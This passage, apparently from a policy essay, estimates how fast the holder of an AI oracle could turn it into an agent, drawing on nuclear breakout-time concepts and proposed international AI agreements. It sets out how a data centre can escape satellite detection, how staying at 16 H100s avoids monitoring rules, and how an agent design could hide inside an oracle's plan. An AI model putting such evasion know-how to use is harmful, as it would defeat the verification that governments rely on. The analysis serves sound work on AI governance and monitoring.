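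For a scaffold, people cause most of the delay. If the holder arranged access beforehand, the middle total would fall from 3 days to 38 hours, 30 of them spent on checks. With enough chips to run the test jobs on 1,000 copies instead of 100, the checks would take 3 hours and the whole conversion about 11. If the oracle gave one answer a day, the conversion would take three weeks.

Each failed post-training run adds only two days in the middle case. A lack of practice material would cause a far longer delay. If the holder had to spend four months recording people at work, the total would rise from 8 days to about 125, even if they looked for chips in the meantime.

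Most of the new model's total time is its training run. Fitting the 84-day run into a week would require a recipe 12 times as efficient, which is about two and a quarter years of progress at the recent threefold yearly rate. Twelve times as many chips would also be enough if they worked together without losses. But the whole conversion would still take longer than a week, because clearing the cluster, post-training and checks take nearly five days in the middle case, even if nothing goes wrong. Finishing everything in a week would leave two and a quarter days for the main run, which would require a recipe about 37 times as efficient.

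The middle case for the new model uses a recipe about as good as today's. A superintelligence could probably provide a better one, so the 100 days are more likely to be too long than too short for a holder who really has 200,000 chips.

Faster training hardly helps a holder who has to wait for new chips. If training took no time, the middle total would fall only from 27 months to 24. If an existing factory could start printing the chips immediately, the total would fall to 15 months.

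### Weeks from a bomb

Conversion time also matters to everyone else, because it limits how long they have to react. Governments have faced a similar problem with states that have no nuclear weapon but could make one.

In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan poses what he calls the nuclear latency question: how quickly could governments with different levels of expertise and technology develop a nuclear weapon if they chose to? *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a summary of a project to predict such times, defines latency as the effective time a state would need to develop a nuclear weapon it could deliver by conventional means. The estimate must also account for how much the state wants the weapon and what it is willing to spend.

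Breakout time usually means only the time a country would take to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Estimates often assume this takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines, raise the share of the explosive form of uranium to about 90%.

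Before an interim deal in 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The 2015 agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium stock, which extended the time to about 12 months for the agreement's first decade. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), an essay critical of the agreement, quotes the US Secretary of State promising a similar increase, from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year". The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By June 2020 estimates had fallen to three to six months. In March 2022 a State Department official put the time at as little as one week.

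The one-year target gave other countries time to respond. The Congressional Research Service quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, as saying the year was meant "to generate an international response" to any Iranian move to build weapons.

Like conversion times, these estimates depend heavily on assumptions. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives two breakout times for the 5,060 centrifuges Iran could operate under the agreement, one year in one scenario and 2.9 months in another.

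The time a country needs also depends heavily on the material it already has. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach 90%, according to the Arms Control Association, so a country with plenty of 20% uranium has already done most of the enrichment. A holder who already runs a capable model is in a similar position, because somebody did the long training before the oracle produced its design.

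In its glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, defines "conversion time" as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal takes 7 to 10 days. Pure compounds and unused mixtures of either take one to three weeks, plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel takes one to three months, and uranium enriched to less than 20% takes three to twelve months. These figures assume that all the factories exist, the processes have been tested, and the rest of the bomb is ready. The IAEA uses them to decide how quickly its inspectors need to detect missing material.

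The agent cases in the table range from hours to years for much the same reason, since each design starts with a different amount of work already done. The IAEA's figures leave out final assembly, but an agent's conversion time runs until the agent does something useful. Iran's breakout time also left out most of the work of building a weapon. A State Department official said in 2022 that this work would take about a year, though the uranium might take only a week.

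### Breakout time for AI

Some writers on AI policy have borrowed the idea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines breakout time as how long a country would take to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement. *AI Breakout Time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes pausing AI development at a level where a skilled, well-funded team would still need two or three years to reach dangerous capabilities. Its author wants a margin for error so that the true time is at least one year.

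The post points out that AI is harder to predict than enrichment. Each kilogram of enriched uranium takes the same work to produce, whereas a more capable AI helps its developers build a better one, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may go faster than the fifth before it. The world also has a large, poorly monitored stock of AI chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that the stock of existing chips could make the breakout time too short for other countries to intervene. If governments dismantled those chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the proposal lets the chips keep running so that people can still use today's AI.

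Growing computing power can shorten the time even if AI itself doesn't improve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause AI development but keep adding chips. At the start, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the pause. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to support the agreement after 18.9 months. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says they are not estimates of real countries' abilities.

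Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a holder who could use every chip for one training run would cut its length from 84 days to a week in about 21 months, even without a better training recipe. Other countries that had planned for three months' warning would then have far less.

### What outsiders could see

A large data centre is hard to hide. At the power per chip given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the new model's 200,000 H100s would draw about 260 megawatts. Drawing that much from the power grid might reveal them, but a state might be able to generate it in secret, since some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

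*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape notice. At 10,000 H100s, or about 10 megawatts, it needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, and satellites can usually find it. At 1,000 chips, it can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity.

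The 10,000-chip limit comes from one analysis, where a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, while an owner may be able to hide a site above the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site of 100,000 chips would be difficult but can't be ruled out.

Finding a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing. If the holder's 200,000 chips were already busy, their power use might barely change when they switched to the new model. Customers might notice worse service, but they wouldn't know why. Inspectors inside the building, or equipment that checks what the chips are running, would give outsiders much better warning. In the middle case, if inspectors noticed the new model on its first day of training, 98 days would remain before the agent worked. If they took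 a month to notice, 68 days would remain, and governments would spend some of those deciding what to do.

New chips would probably give the longest warning. The holder would need a factory, specialised machines and suppliers, and only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find hidden data centres. The same records might reveal an unusual chip order, although it could look like an order for any other new product.

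Post-training is much less visible. The 100 chips in the example could sit in the shipping container or in rented space in a commercial data centre. The run would use roughly 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP at 35% utilisation, less than half the level at which the proposed international agreement would start monitoring training. The agreement would still require those chips to be in a monitored building, because it would allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent anywhere else.

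The trillion-weight model in the earlier example happens to need 16 H100s to run, so a holder could run an agent built around it without breaking the agreement's rule on unmonitored chips. In a monitored data centre, inspectors would see only inference, which the agreement allows for existing models. If the model was already answering questions, a scaffold would add only a few files and some network traffic, so outsiders would have almost no warning.

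Some disagreements about warning are about whether progress depends on things that outsiders can count. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides, because a better algorithm can bring a sudden advance. It mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025. It also warns of false alarms, such as when chips stockpiled for a national cloud service are mistaken for a sign of a race to superintelligence. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that rival powers would see the critical threshold coming.

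IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a more hopeful case in which AI improves over months or years and a rival has time to notice. It acknowledges that an unexpected breakthrough could catch the rival unprepared, but says this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. That argument may hold for creating the oracle, which would probably take a large and lengthy effort. It gives little reassurance about the agent, because a superintelligence's design could easily be a breakthrough that nobody else knew about.

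### How close an oracle's holder is to having agents

If the scaffold works, outsiders might as well treat the holder of an oracle as someone who already has agents. They can't count on seeing the conversion, and in the middle case it would take only three days. The proposed agreement is meant to stop AI development before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, because rules on training would then no longer be enough. An oracle that could design dangerous agents for existing models would be such a system.

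Debugging, checks and integration still leave a gap, which is four weeks in the table's high case even for a scaffold. If the scaffold isn't reliable enough, the holder needs post-training or a new model, and the gap grows to between a week and a year. These delays help outsiders only if outsiders know about them. A bank that refuses to deal with an unfamiliar program may delay the agent for a month without suspecting what it is.

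Whoever runs the oracle may be best placed to notice a conversion, since they can record its answers much as inspectors can watch an enrichment plant. A request for an agent would stand out, and so might a long program in an answer to an innocent question. But this doesn't help if the holder runs the oracle alone, and the staff might miss an agent design hidden in a complicated plan.

Iran's history shows that being close to a bomb is different from having one. In March 2024, two years after the one-week estimate, US intelligence still judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association stresses that breakout time measures a country's capability, not its intentions. The holder of an oracle might likewise keep it for years without ever building an agent.

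The comparison is less reassuring in two respects. Rushing to build a bomb risks sanctions or a military strike, whereas trying a scaffold costs little and the holder can delete it the same afternoon. A single untested bomb also has limited military value, so a country would want several, which would take more uranium and time. A holder with one working agent can copy it.
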